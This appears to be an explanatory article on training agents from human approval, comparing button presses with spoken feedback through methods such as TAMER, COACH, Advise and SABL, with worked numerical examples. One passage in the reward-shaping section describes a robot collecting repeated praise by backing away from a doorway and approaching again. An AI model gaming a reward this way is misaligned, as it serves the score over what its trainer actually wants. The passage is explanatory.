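# Spoken evaluations and button presses as feedback for training interactive agents

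## Two ways to tell an agent how it is doing

Interactive reinforcement learning trains a robot or computer program, called the agent, through live human judgement. The agent does something, a person watching (the trainer) approves or disapproves, and the agent changes its behaviour to win more approval. This cycle may repeat every couple of seconds for half an hour. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) call this "shaping", a term from B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning. They argue that it is practical because most people who know what a machine ought to do cannot program it, and often they cannot demonstrate the task either. For example, someone who would crash a helicopter within seconds can still tell a good flight from a bad one.

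Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent did, as opposed to an instruction about what to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a household robot. The robot's owner gives evaluative feedback if she says she disliked how it cleaned the furniture, and an instruction if she tells it to use a different cleaner. A trainer can give an evaluation by pressing one of two buttons, good or bad, or by saying it aloud.

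### Reward, and what goes into it

A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, so far as it matters to the task. An action is what the agent does next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and training changes that rule. For example, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a wheeled robot named Nexi to move around an object on the floor. Nexi's state consists of the distance and angle to the object, and its four actions are turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying still. One possible policy is to turn towards the object, move forward once it is straight ahead, and stay still when it is close.

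Reward is a number for how desirable an action is in a state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a function that computes it, and the agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. For many real tasks nobody can write that function, and Metz and colleagues observe that defining a valid one may be as hard as solving the task. The trainer's judgements then have to stand in for it. The reward function describes what the trainer wants, while a button press or a remark is only fallible evidence of what she wants. The literature's terms blur this distinction, since Knox and Stone call the trainer's signal "reinforcement" and the paper on Nexi calls it "human reward".

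What the trainer wants usually has several parts. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The person may care about whether the mug stays upright and how close to the table it travels. Each such measurable property of behaviour is a feature, and the usual assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of features:

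R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

Here s is the state and a the action, each φ measures one feature, and each w is a reward weight, a number that states how much the trainer likes (or, if negative, dislikes) that feature. Suppose, with invented figures, that uprightness has weight 5 and closeness to the table weight 2, and that both features run from 0 to 1. A motion that scores 1 for uprightness and 0.5 for closeness earns 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. One that hugs the table but tips the mug, scoring 0.4 and 1, earns 4. An agent that had the weights could work out the better motion for itself. It doesn't have them. Losey and colleagues treat the weights as a hidden quantity that only the person has access to, and one that differs between people and can change from one day to the next. (In their experiments the person corrects the arm by pushing it, so the feedback is neither a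 press nor a remark, but the hidden weights are the same kind of thing.)

The weighted sum cannot capture some preferences. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, study a person who wants the robot to keep away from a laptop when it carries an open cup, but does not mind when the cup is closed. No pair of weights on "over the laptop" and "cup open" captures this, because a penalty on the laptop feature also applies to closed cups, and a penalty on the open cup applies everywhere in the room. The sum needs a separate feature for the combination, which a designer can write in or a neural network can learn from examples, as in their experiments.

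### A remote control and a voice

Nexi's trainer held a presentation remote with one button that sent +1 to the learning program and another that sent −1. Suppose the trainer wants Nexi to go to the object, which is to the robot's left. Nexi starts a turn to the right that lasts two and a half seconds, and the trainer presses the negative button before it ends. When Nexi later turns left, the trainer presses the positive button, and the program now has one example of each. The trainer could give no other feedback, since the remote's two remaining buttons only switched learning on and off and made the robot stand still.

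With this equipment, Knox and colleagues taught five behaviours without altering the algorithm. In one, Nexi had to turn its back on the object, and in another it had to swing from side to side like a child deprived of a toy. The right button to press for the same left turn could therefore change between sessions, depending on which behaviour the trainer had in mind. The first author did all the training, so the study doesn't show how a newcomer would have managed. This kind of two-valued feedback is called binary critique. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is popular because people without expertise can give it just by clicking "+" or "−".

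People use speech quite differently from button presses. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues put people in a room with a robotic dinosaur that was choosing toy buildings to knock down, and let them say what they liked. In an invented example, the dinosaur moves towards a building it should leave alone, and the participant cries "no, no, not that one!" before it gets there. It changes course, and she says, with rising pitch, "yes, good, good!" Kim and colleagues found that people spoke before the robot had completed an action, put intense emotion into their voices without being prompted, and changed what they said according to how the learner had been performing. The last finding makes a remark harder to interpret on its own, since praise may mean something different after a run of failures than after a run of successes.

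In Metz and colleagues' terms, every interface must translate the raw signal into a feedback value and a target, which is the behaviour or feature that the value concerns. This translation can be trivial for a button press on the remote, which already delivers a number, but spoken language needs a statistical model to produce the value, and the model can be wrong.

### Medium, scale and content

Pressing buttons on the remote and speaking to the dinosaur differ in at least three ways. One uses the finger and the other the voice. The scale also differs, because a button has two values while a speaker can express degrees of approval, such as "fine" or "excellent". The content may differ too, since a press applies to everything the agent just did, whereas a speaker can single out a feature and say "too fast". Researchers have built interfaces that separate these differences, which helps avoid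 crediting the voice itself with effects of scale or content.

Knox and Stone list push-buttons and a spoken "yes" or "no" as ways of giving the same feedback. Their method, TAMER, needs only a signal that converts to a number for approval or disapproval, and the trainers in their experiments used two keys on a keyboard. A trainer who says only "good" and "bad" is also giving a binary signal. Designers can reduce richer speech to a similarly simple signal by accident. The simplest method Metz and colleagues mention for translating language is a sentiment classifier, which sorts utterances into positive, neutral and negative and outputs +1, 0 or −1. If an ecstatic trainer says "that was perfect, much gentler with the cup", the agent receives only +1, the same signal a button press would have sent.

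Silent feedback can also be graded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainer dragged the mouse up to make a box greener or down to make it redder, then released the button to send a value from −1 to 1. Silent feedback can even concern a specific object. The researchers told participants that if they first clicked on an object, such as a bowl or a tray, the message would apply to that object alone. The learning algorithm actually ignored the click and applied every message to the whole situation, because the researchers wanted to see what people would try to express. Many participants noticed that the clicks made no difference and stopped using them. An interface can therefore let trainers express more than the algorithm uses, so anyone assessing a feedback channel needs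 to check both.

The same experiment shows that trainers will also use a slider meant for evaluation to give instructions. Of the 18 participants, 15 gave rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues interpret as a hint about what Sophie should pick up next.

Typed chat separates content from voice in another way. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) collected messages from people who were teaching a partner which coloured shapes to gather in a computer game. "I think Yellow is bad" names a feature, while "Not a good move" only gives a verdict. Language lets a trainer name a feature but doesn't require her to. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer will sometimes be sure that the agent did badly but unable to determine why, so she can only give a verdict, whatever the interface.

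| Interface | Medium | Scale | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-button remote (Knox and colleagues) | finger | two values | whole behaviour |
| Spoken "yes" or "no" (Knox and Stone) | voice | two values | whole behaviour |
| Mouse slider (Thomaz and colleagues) | finger | any value from −1 to 1 | whole situation |
| Mouse slider after a click on an object | finger | any value from −1 to 1 | one object |
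| Typed chat (Sumers and colleagues) | finger | degrees, through wording | whole behaviour or a named feature |
| Free speech | voice | degrees, through wording and tone | whole behaviour or a named feature |

Suppose a laboratory reports that agents learn faster from free speech than from two buttons. The gain might have come from using the voice, which let trainers keep their eyes on the robot and their hands free. It might have come from expressing degrees of approval, in which case a slider would have worked as well. Or it might have come from trainers saying what was wrong, in which case a row of labelled buttons would have captured most of it at much lower cost. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because free speech and the two-button remote differ in every column of the table. Comparing buttons with a spoken "yes" or "no" would isolate the effect of the medium, and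 comparing buttons with a slider would isolate the effect of the scale.

Some of the best-known results on learning from language feedback come from typed text. Sumers and colleagues open with the example of a cleaning robot whose owner tells it "Great job" or complains about finding it in the kitchen, but the teachers in their experiments typed into a chat window. The learner had eight seconds to act, and then the teacher had unlimited time to write. The messages had no speech recognition errors and no tone of voice. There was also little doubt about which behaviour the praise concerned, since the round was over before the teacher began to type. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, shouted at a dinosaur while it was still acting. The chat results are good evidence about what an agent can gain from feedback that names a feature, but much weaker evidence about what it can gain from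 spoken feedback.

### The robot with the mug

One small example makes the value of content easier to judge. It combines the coffee mug of Losey and colleagues with the laptop that Ngui and colleagues put on the table. A robot arm carries a mug across a desk. Four features may matter to the trainer, and each is either present on a given trip (1) or absent (0):

- the mug passes over a laptop;
- the arm moves fast;
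- the mug tilts;
- the arm brushes past a person.

Exactly one of these four bothers the trainer, and she is indifferent to the other three. The robot has the list but no information about which one bothers her. One reward weight is therefore −1 and the rest are 0, so the candidates are (−1, 0, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −1).

If the arm makes a trip with all four faults, the weighted sum is −1 under every candidate. The robot can register the trainer's displeasure, but that displeasure fits all four explanations equally well.

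This ambiguity also arises outside toy problems. Ngui and colleagues note that when a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the same movement also takes it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these changes. They tested the problem by placing a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid next to a laptop that it did. None of the models they tried identified the laptop as the relevant object from corrections to the robot's motion alone. One of them succeeded when the corrections instead moved the laptop and left the robot's motion unchanged. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so the result concerns what the algorithms can learn from corrections, not how people behave.

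The example is simplified. Tilt and speed come in degrees, and most people who object to a tilted mug would also object to a jostled elbow. There is some precedent for assuming a single cause, though. Losey and colleagues found that people who push a robot arm often change things they didn't mean to, so they built a version of their learner that updates only the feature most closely tied to each correction. The assumption that the list is complete is harder to defend. A real trainer may be annoyed by something the designer never thought to measure, such as the whine of the motors, and then none of the four candidates is right.

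## How an agent learns from button presses

When the trainer presses the negative button, the program that controls the arm with the mug receives the number −1, and it has a log of what the arm has just done. Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to use such numbers to improve an agent's behaviour. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would judge each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted approval.

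Most reinforcement learning agents estimate the total future reward that will follow an action, because an action that brings no immediate reward can lead to reward later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers these later consequences when she gives feedback. For example, she presses the negative button when a car heads for a cliff, before it goes over. Her press therefore labels recent behaviour directly, and the agent only has to learn to predict the labels. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in the order the trainer would.

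### From a press to a changed prediction

At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the previous step. If she has, it compares the press with the model's prediction and adjusts the model in proportion to the difference. If she hasn't, it doesn't change the model, because she may have looked away or may have stopped training because she is satisfied. Either way, the agent then picks its next action.

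The difficulty is working out which action a press refers to. In Tetris, where Knox and Stone's agent placed less than one piece per second, the trainer could judge each placement before the next. They also used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. There the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER therefore spreads each press over several recent steps. A step's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

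cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Here step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, and f is the distribution of the trainer's reaction time. The shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to be equally likely and ruled out all others. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. (Speech has delays of its own, so this window would not suit a spoken "no".)

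With a linear model, the update is:

x = c₁φ(1) + c₂φ(2) + … + cₙφ(n)

error = h − w·x

new w = w + α × error × x

φ(i) is the list of feature values at step i, so x is their credit-weighted average. The press is h, the model's prediction of it is w·x, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one press can move the weights. These weights predict presses. They are the agent's stand-in for the hidden reward weights.

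### Three presses for two features

Suppose the laptop is what bothers the trainer of the mug-carrying robot. Each trip counts as one action, and she presses a button at the end of it, so the credit doesn't have to be divided among several actions. The learning rate is 0.2 and all weights start at zero. Tilt and brushing past a person never occur, so we only need to track two weights.

| Run | Over laptop | Fast | Press | Prediction | Error | Laptop weight afterwards | Speed weight afterwards |
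|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.36 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.36 | +0.04 |

Both features are present on run 1, so their weights fall by the same amount. Run 2 adds 0.2 × −0.8 = −0.16 to the laptop weight and leaves the speed weight unchanged. Run 3 adds 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 to the speed weight, so the agent needs three presses to learn that speed was not the problem.

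The result also depended on having the right three runs. After run 1, an agent that always takes the best-looking option will choose a slow trip clear of the laptop whenever it can. The trainer will approve, but with both features at zero her press changes neither weight, so the arm may keep avoiding speed unnecessarily. Knox and Stone found that always taking the best-looking option gave enough variety in their tasks, because repeated disapproval eventually lowers a bad action's predicted rating below that of some untried alternative. They add that an agent needs another way to explore when the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions. The mug trainer does know that speed is harmless, but she can't express it until the arm moves fast again.

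The choice of features causes a second problem in this example. Speed is the only feature that can account for the approval on run 3. If the three runs kept repeating, the speed weight would rise to about +0.7 and the laptop weight would fall to about −1.3, so the arm would learn to prefer fast trips even though the trainer is indifferent to speed. A designer can fix this by adding a feature that always equals 1. Weights of 1 on that feature, −2 on the laptop and 0 on speed then fit all three presses exactly.

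### How well TAMER did

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while a rival method considered fast at the time needed 120 games to reach 50. But most trainers stopped pressing buttons by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Methods that search over whole policies without a trainer learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

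The result in Mountain Car was less dramatic. The baseline was Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the task's own reward. One version of it was tuned for performance over twenty attempts. TAMER agents beat this version during the first five attempts and were about level with it after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this version.

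A later pilot suggests how much such results depend on what trainers are told. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 students teach an agent two simple control tasks, both by pressing buttons and by steering it. Steering worked better on both tasks. The button-trained agents did better after the researchers began telling students to press often, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

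### A press as a comment on improvement

TAMER works best when the trainer judges the same action the same way throughout. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a model that keeps adjusting to new presses. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested for such an effect and based a different method on it.

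Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without stepping on green squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds it walked straight through the green, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. People whose dog had walked through the green gave the first step of the third round a median rating of +24. The median was −23.5 among people whose dog had already been taking the detour and −18 among those whose dog had taken the shortest safe route. Ratings varied widely within each group, but whether the median was positive or negative depended on what the dog had done before.

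The same could happen with the mug. If the arm has been crossing the middle of the laptop and now crosses only a corner, the trainer may well press the positive button. A week later, when the arm usually goes round the laptop, the trainer presses the negative button for crossing the same corner. In TAMER, the two presses are contradictory labels for the same action.

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), removes the contradiction by treating a press as an estimate of the action's advantage:

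A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward, with later reward counting for less, if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as it currently does. V is the same total if it behaves as it currently does from the start. The advantage, Q − V, is positive when the action is better than the agent's current behavior. As the agent adopts a better action, the action becomes part of that behavior and its advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on.

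COACH keeps no model of the trainer. It uses each press to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The numbers θ determine the policy, f is the press, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Moving θ along the gradient ∇π makes the action more likely, so a positive press raises the action's probability, a negative press lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π makes the updates for rare actions larger, to make up for how seldom they occur. If presses match the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

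For fast robots, MacGlashan and colleagues applied each press to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, with a weaker effect on older actions. A co-author then taught a wheeled TurtleBot five behaviours using a games controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed on the other two, which the trainer had built from simpler behaviours.

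The researchers also constructed a case in which praise makes TAMER unlearn a behavior. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large value, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with one press, and the robot drove off. One press was less than the model predicted, so the praise lowered the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. This is a real weakness of TAMER, but the comparison slightly favors COACH because the trainer was one of COACH's designers and used the training techniques it was built for.

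COACH depends on the trainer knowing roughly how the agent currently behaves, which she can learn only by watching it. It also works poorly if she presses "good" for anything acceptable. If she approves equally of a good route and a better one, her presses strengthen whichever route the agent took, without steering it towards the better one.

### A press as fallible evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, start from the observation that turning "yes, that's right" into a reward requires somebody to choose a number, and that the best number depends on how reliable the feedback is. In their method, Advise, a press is evidence about whether an action is right, and the evidence may be wrong. C is the probability that a press is correct, and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a given state. The probability that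 the action is right is then:

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

When the trainer's reliability, C, is 0.8, one net approval gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is optimal. Two net approvals raise it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. When approvals and disapprovals balance, the probability is 0.5. If C is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however often the trainer presses a button. Advise also lets the agent learn from the task's own reward. It multiplies the probabilities from the two sources, so the more certain source has more influence on the choice of action.

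A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still amounts to converting them into values. Δ is a number, but it measures the strength of the evidence that an action is right. Ten approvals in Advise make that nearly certain, but they don't make the action ten times as good.

Advise and TAMER respond differently when a trainer contradicts herself. Suppose she approves of an action three times, then disapproves once. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a single feature that is present, TAMER's prediction rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, then drops to 0.19. A second disapproval takes it just below zero. In Advise, with C at 0.8, the probability rises to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98, then returns to 0.94, and it takes four disapprovals in total to bring it below one half. TAMER gives recent presses more weight, which helps if the trainer has changed her mind,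 while Advise ignores the order of presses, which helps if she pressed the wrong button by mistake.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher judged every action correctly, Advise improved on an unaided learner by more than three rival methods did. When the teacher gave feedback half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, two of the three scored higher than Advise on Pac-Man. Learning speed also depended on the agent's estimate of C, the teacher's reliability. When the true reliability was 80 per cent and the agent assumed 55 per cent, it learned hardly faster than with no teacher. Assuming perfect reliability sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that it can leave an agent with a poor policy when feedback is rare.

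In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people, who judged recorded Pac-Man games by pressing one key for "correct" and another for "bad". On the harder of two boards, agents averaged 354 points with no teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The simulated teacher marked all but one way of winning as wrong, whereas people accepted several.

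The formula also assumes that a trainer's mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. With C at 0.8, five repetitions of the same mistake lead the agent to assign the wrong answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. Griffith and colleagues left the reaction-time problem for later work, so Advise as published needs actions slow enough for the trainer to judge one by one.

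### Silence as a signal

A trainer who presses only when she is pleased gives away something each time she doesn't press. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this into a method called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL). Their model of a trainer has three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. When she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺, and when she thinks it was wrong, with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is therefore:

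- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten (ε = 0.1) and stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions she thinks are right (μ⁺ = 0.1) and 90 per cent of those she thinks are wrong (μ⁻ = 0.9). She is then silent after 18 per cent of the actions that are actually right and 82 per cent of those that are wrong. If the agent initially gave an action a 50 per cent chance of being right, her silence lowers that to 18 per cent. A negative button press would lower it to 10 per cent, so her silence is almost as informative. If she instead usually punished wrong actions and seldom praised right ones, her silence would raise the probability to 82 per cent.

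An agent that assumes the wrong habit will therefore learn the opposite of what its trainer meant. The cautious choice is to set μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal. Silence then carries no information, and the calculation becomes the one in Advise with C equal to 1 − ε. Loftin and colleagues wrote a version, I-SABL, that infers the trainer's habit during training. Once the agent has learned from presses which action is right in some situations, it can check whether silence there tended to follow right actions or wrong ones.

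In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) tested both versions with volunteers who taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats approaching from twelve directions. In the first study, SABL had the cautious setting, so it learned nothing from silence. It learned the full task in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 per cent for a simplified relative of TAMER and 19 per cent for an algorithm that counted silence as a reward of zero. That gap reflects how the algorithms interpreted presses. The second study isolated the value of silence by comparing I-SABL, which learned the full task in 50 per cent of sessions, with SABL, which did so in 23 per cent. Nearly all of the volunteers in the second study had some experience of training dogs, and most rewarded right actions and gave no feedback on wrong ones. I-SABL has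 less silence to learn from when trainers press buttons for both right and wrong actions.

Telling trainers what silence will mean may not settle how an agent should interpret it. When Cederborg and colleagues tried this, participants were silent about 30 per cent of the time, and the agents learned better if they counted that silence as approval, even when participants had been told it would count as disapproval. The researchers caution that the recorded games contained mostly sensible play, so a bias towards approval would have helped in any case.

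### What researchers use now

These methods date from 2009 to 2017, and researchers now treat them mainly as starting points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts them by what the feedback changes. In TAMER and its neural-network successor, Deep TAMER, predicted approval replaces the task's reward, whereas in Advise and COACH the feedback changes the policy. D-COACH is a different kind of method despite its name. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes the trainer as telling the robot in which direction to change its action, which is a correction rather than a judgement.

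*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) still uses live numerical feedback, but addresses the shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues measured. It compares only scores that a trainer gave within a short stretch of time and turns them into preferences between pairs of behaviours. It then pools the reward models learned from different people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) avoids live judgement by having people rate recorded clips of up to 200 time steps, so no press has to be matched to a moment. In *GAINS* (2026), a person watches a robot and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. People intervene at different moments in similar situations, partly because of reaction time, so the algorithm learns the full distribution of possible outcomes instead of an average.

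Good-or-bad verdicts are now also used to train software agents that operate a computer, though a person need not give them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a vision-language model takes the final screenshot and returns 1 if the task appears complete and 0 if not. The training procedure corrects for the evaluator's errors, much as Advise allows for a trainer who is sometimes wrong. Both methods need feedback that is more accurate than guessing.

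## Turning spoken praise and criticism into a score

TAMER and COACH both need numerical feedback. A button press supplies a number directly, but if a trainer says "that was fine, I suppose", a program has to convert the remark into one. The program can look the words up in a table, estimate how positive the sentence is, or ignore the words and measure the tone of voice. In principle, each method can produce graded feedback, in which "excellent" counts for more than "good". TAMER and COACH would use the difference, but Advise would not, because it only counts approvals and disapprovals.

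The program also has to decide whether a remark is an evaluation. Kim and colleagues divide what people said to the robotic dinosaur into three phases. Direction comes before the robot acts, guidance comes while it is signalling what it intends to do, and feedback comes after it has finished. "Not that one" is guidance if the dinosaur is still on its way to a building. A program that scores the remark −1 and applies the score to the last completed action will punish the wrong action. Most of the experiments below avoid this problem because people comment only after the robot has acted and stopped.

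### A fixed table of words

The simplest converter is a list of words with a number next to each. Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010), in *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, used one to train a simulated robot by voice, with a vocabulary of about 250 Spanish words. "Excellent" was worth +50, "good" +10, "bad" −10 and "terrible" −50. The program added the score to the reward that the task itself provided:

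total reward = r + f

Here r is the task's reward and f is the score of the remark. Researchers call such additions reward shaping. They can help a lot in navigation, where the task may give little reward until the robot arrives. Without help, a robot can wander for a long time before it learns anything, but a "good" halfway to the goal gives it something to learn from sooner.

The robot learned four navigation tasks, and the researchers repeated each experiment three times. Spoken feedback cut the average learning time by 74 per cent. On one task, the robot still learned when roughly a fifth of the words were misrecognised, but it took about 70 per cent longer than with perfect recognition.

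The experiment compared a robot that had a human helper with one that had none, so the large benefit it found is a benefit of having a trainer. Nobody trained the robot with buttons. Once the program has looked up the spoken word, it sends the learning algorithm one of a few fixed numbers, and a keypad with keys for +50, +10, −10 and −50 would have sent the same ones. The experiment did not test whether people would have used the keys as often or as accurately as they used speech.

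A table has practical advantages all the same. A designer can read it, predict what any remark will do and correct an entry that turns out to be wrong. Its main weakness is that it contains only the words somebody thought to put in. Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, make this objection to earlier voice-trained systems, whose agents may struggle when the trainer says something that is not on the list. (They also cite the value of "excellent" in the 2010 study as +100, when it was +50.)

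A list can cover more phrases if the system matches the recogniser's output to the nearest entry. Cruz and colleagues did this in 2015 with spoken commands for a robot arm, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. This works well for small errors, since "god" is one edit away from "good", but it handles meaning badly. "Not bad" is four edits from "bad" and five from "good", so if those were the only two entries, a trainer who said "not bad" would have given the robot −10.

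The size of the scores also matters, because praise can outweigh the task's own reward. Suppose that reaching a doorway is worth 100 and that the trainer says "good", worth 10, whenever the robot moves towards it. The robot can earn another 10 each time it backs away and approaches again. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, ten laps are worth as much as arriving. An attentive trainer will stop praising after the second lap, which is one reason to have a person give the feedback. Scores of 1 and −1 would also cut the gain from each lap to a tenth.

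### Recognising the sentence, then scoring its sentiment

Jeon and colleagues wanted a trainer to be able to say anything. They used a small humanoid robot, NAO, which had to keep a table (a box 31 centimetres long) level while a person held the other end. The person could hold it still or raise or lower it by a little or a lot, and the robot had to respond by bending or straightening its knees. A neural network used the picture from the robot's lower camera to estimate the future reward of each possible knee movement.

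Google's speech-to-text service transcribed each remark, and Google's language service then gave the text a sentiment score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). "Well done" scored 0.8, "fine" 0.6, "try again" −0.5 and "that is not how you do it" −0.699. If the speech-to-text service could not make out a remark, the system treated it as if the trainer had said nothing.

As in the navigation study, the system added the score to the task reward. The task reward was +0.5 when the table ended level, −0.3 when it did not, and −0.5 when the robot chose a movement that made no sense for what the person was doing. The robot therefore received 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for a level table followed by "well done", and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 if the person said "fine" instead. It received −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 for a tilted table followed by "try again".

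To test the two programs, the researchers collected 100 short phrases, half of them positive and half negative. The recogniser got 86 per cent of the sentences right, and the sentiment analyser 96 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent and every misrecognised sentence loses its score, about 83 per cent of remarks reach the robot as intended. The real figure could be higher, since praise with one misrecognised word may still be scored as positive. A remark scored with the wrong sign does more harm than one the recogniser drops. For example, a score of −0.5 for "Well done" would exactly cancel the reward for a level table.

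The phrases were also rather easy ones. They came from two published lists of words with known sentiment and from a collection of classroom English, so most of them state a verdict outright. People who are watching a robot often don't. "The mug's over the laptop again" is plainly a complaint to anyone who knows the trainer, but nothing in the wording is negative. "Great, you've spilled it" contains a word of praise. A sentiment analyser estimates how positive a piece of text is, and for remarks like these that is a poor guide to what the speaker thinks of the robot's behaviour. (Remarks such as "too fast" add the further problem of what the score should apply to, which needs a different kind of method.)

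The researchers ran the learning experiments in a simulation and used the physical robot only as a proof of concept. The simulation presented random pictures of the table, and a trainer watched the result of each movement and spoke into a microphone. Every training run lasted 20,000 episodes. In one version, the trainer gave 100 remarks at the start. In another, the trainer gave ten every 2,000 episodes, also 100 in total. The baseline had no remarks. The researchers did 30 runs of each version and counted how many ended with the best possible policy, one that always brings the table back to level. They repeated this with different optimisers, which are procedures for adjusting a network's weights.

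| Optimiser | No remarks | 100 remarks at the start | 10 remarks every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Adam | 73% | 96% | 60% |
| Adagrad | 43% | 56% | not reported |
| Adadelta | 63% | 76% | not reported |

The 96 per cent for Adam means that 29 of 30 runs succeeded, compared with 22 without remarks. The other optimisers gained less, and the gap of two runs with SGD could easily be chance. But all four did better with early remarks, and in total 95 of 120 runs succeeded with them, compared with 78 without.

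Spreading the remarks out removed the benefit. With Adam, 18 of 30 runs succeeded, which is clearly worse than the 29 with early remarks, though not clearly worse than the 22 with none. Jeon and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the network's prediction error during these runs and concluded that the occasional remarks had disturbed the learning. The scores fit this explanation, because the same good movement earned 0.5 in most episodes but 1.1 or 1.3 in the few where the trainer spoke. Once a network has learned to predict one value, its error jumps when the movement earns the other. If all the remarks come at the start, the network has 19,900 episodes without remarks in which to correct its predictions.

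It is less clear what the robot learned from the remarks themselves. The trainer's job was to praise the robot when the table was level and criticise it when it was not. The task's reward already made this distinction without error in every episode, so the spoken feedback gave the robot no new information and only made the rewards and penalties larger in half a per cent of the episodes. A script that added 0.7 to the reward for a level table and subtracted 0.7 for a tilted one in the first 100 episodes might have done just as well. The study tested neither such a script nor buttons, so it cannot show that speech is better than button presses. It does show that the whole chain, from microphone to network, can run on off-the-shelf parts and help despite its errors.

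### The voice without the words

A transcript leaves out prosody, which is the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. This is a serious loss if trainers express much of their approval through prosody, as the people who shouted at the robotic dinosaur did. A score can also be based on prosody alone.

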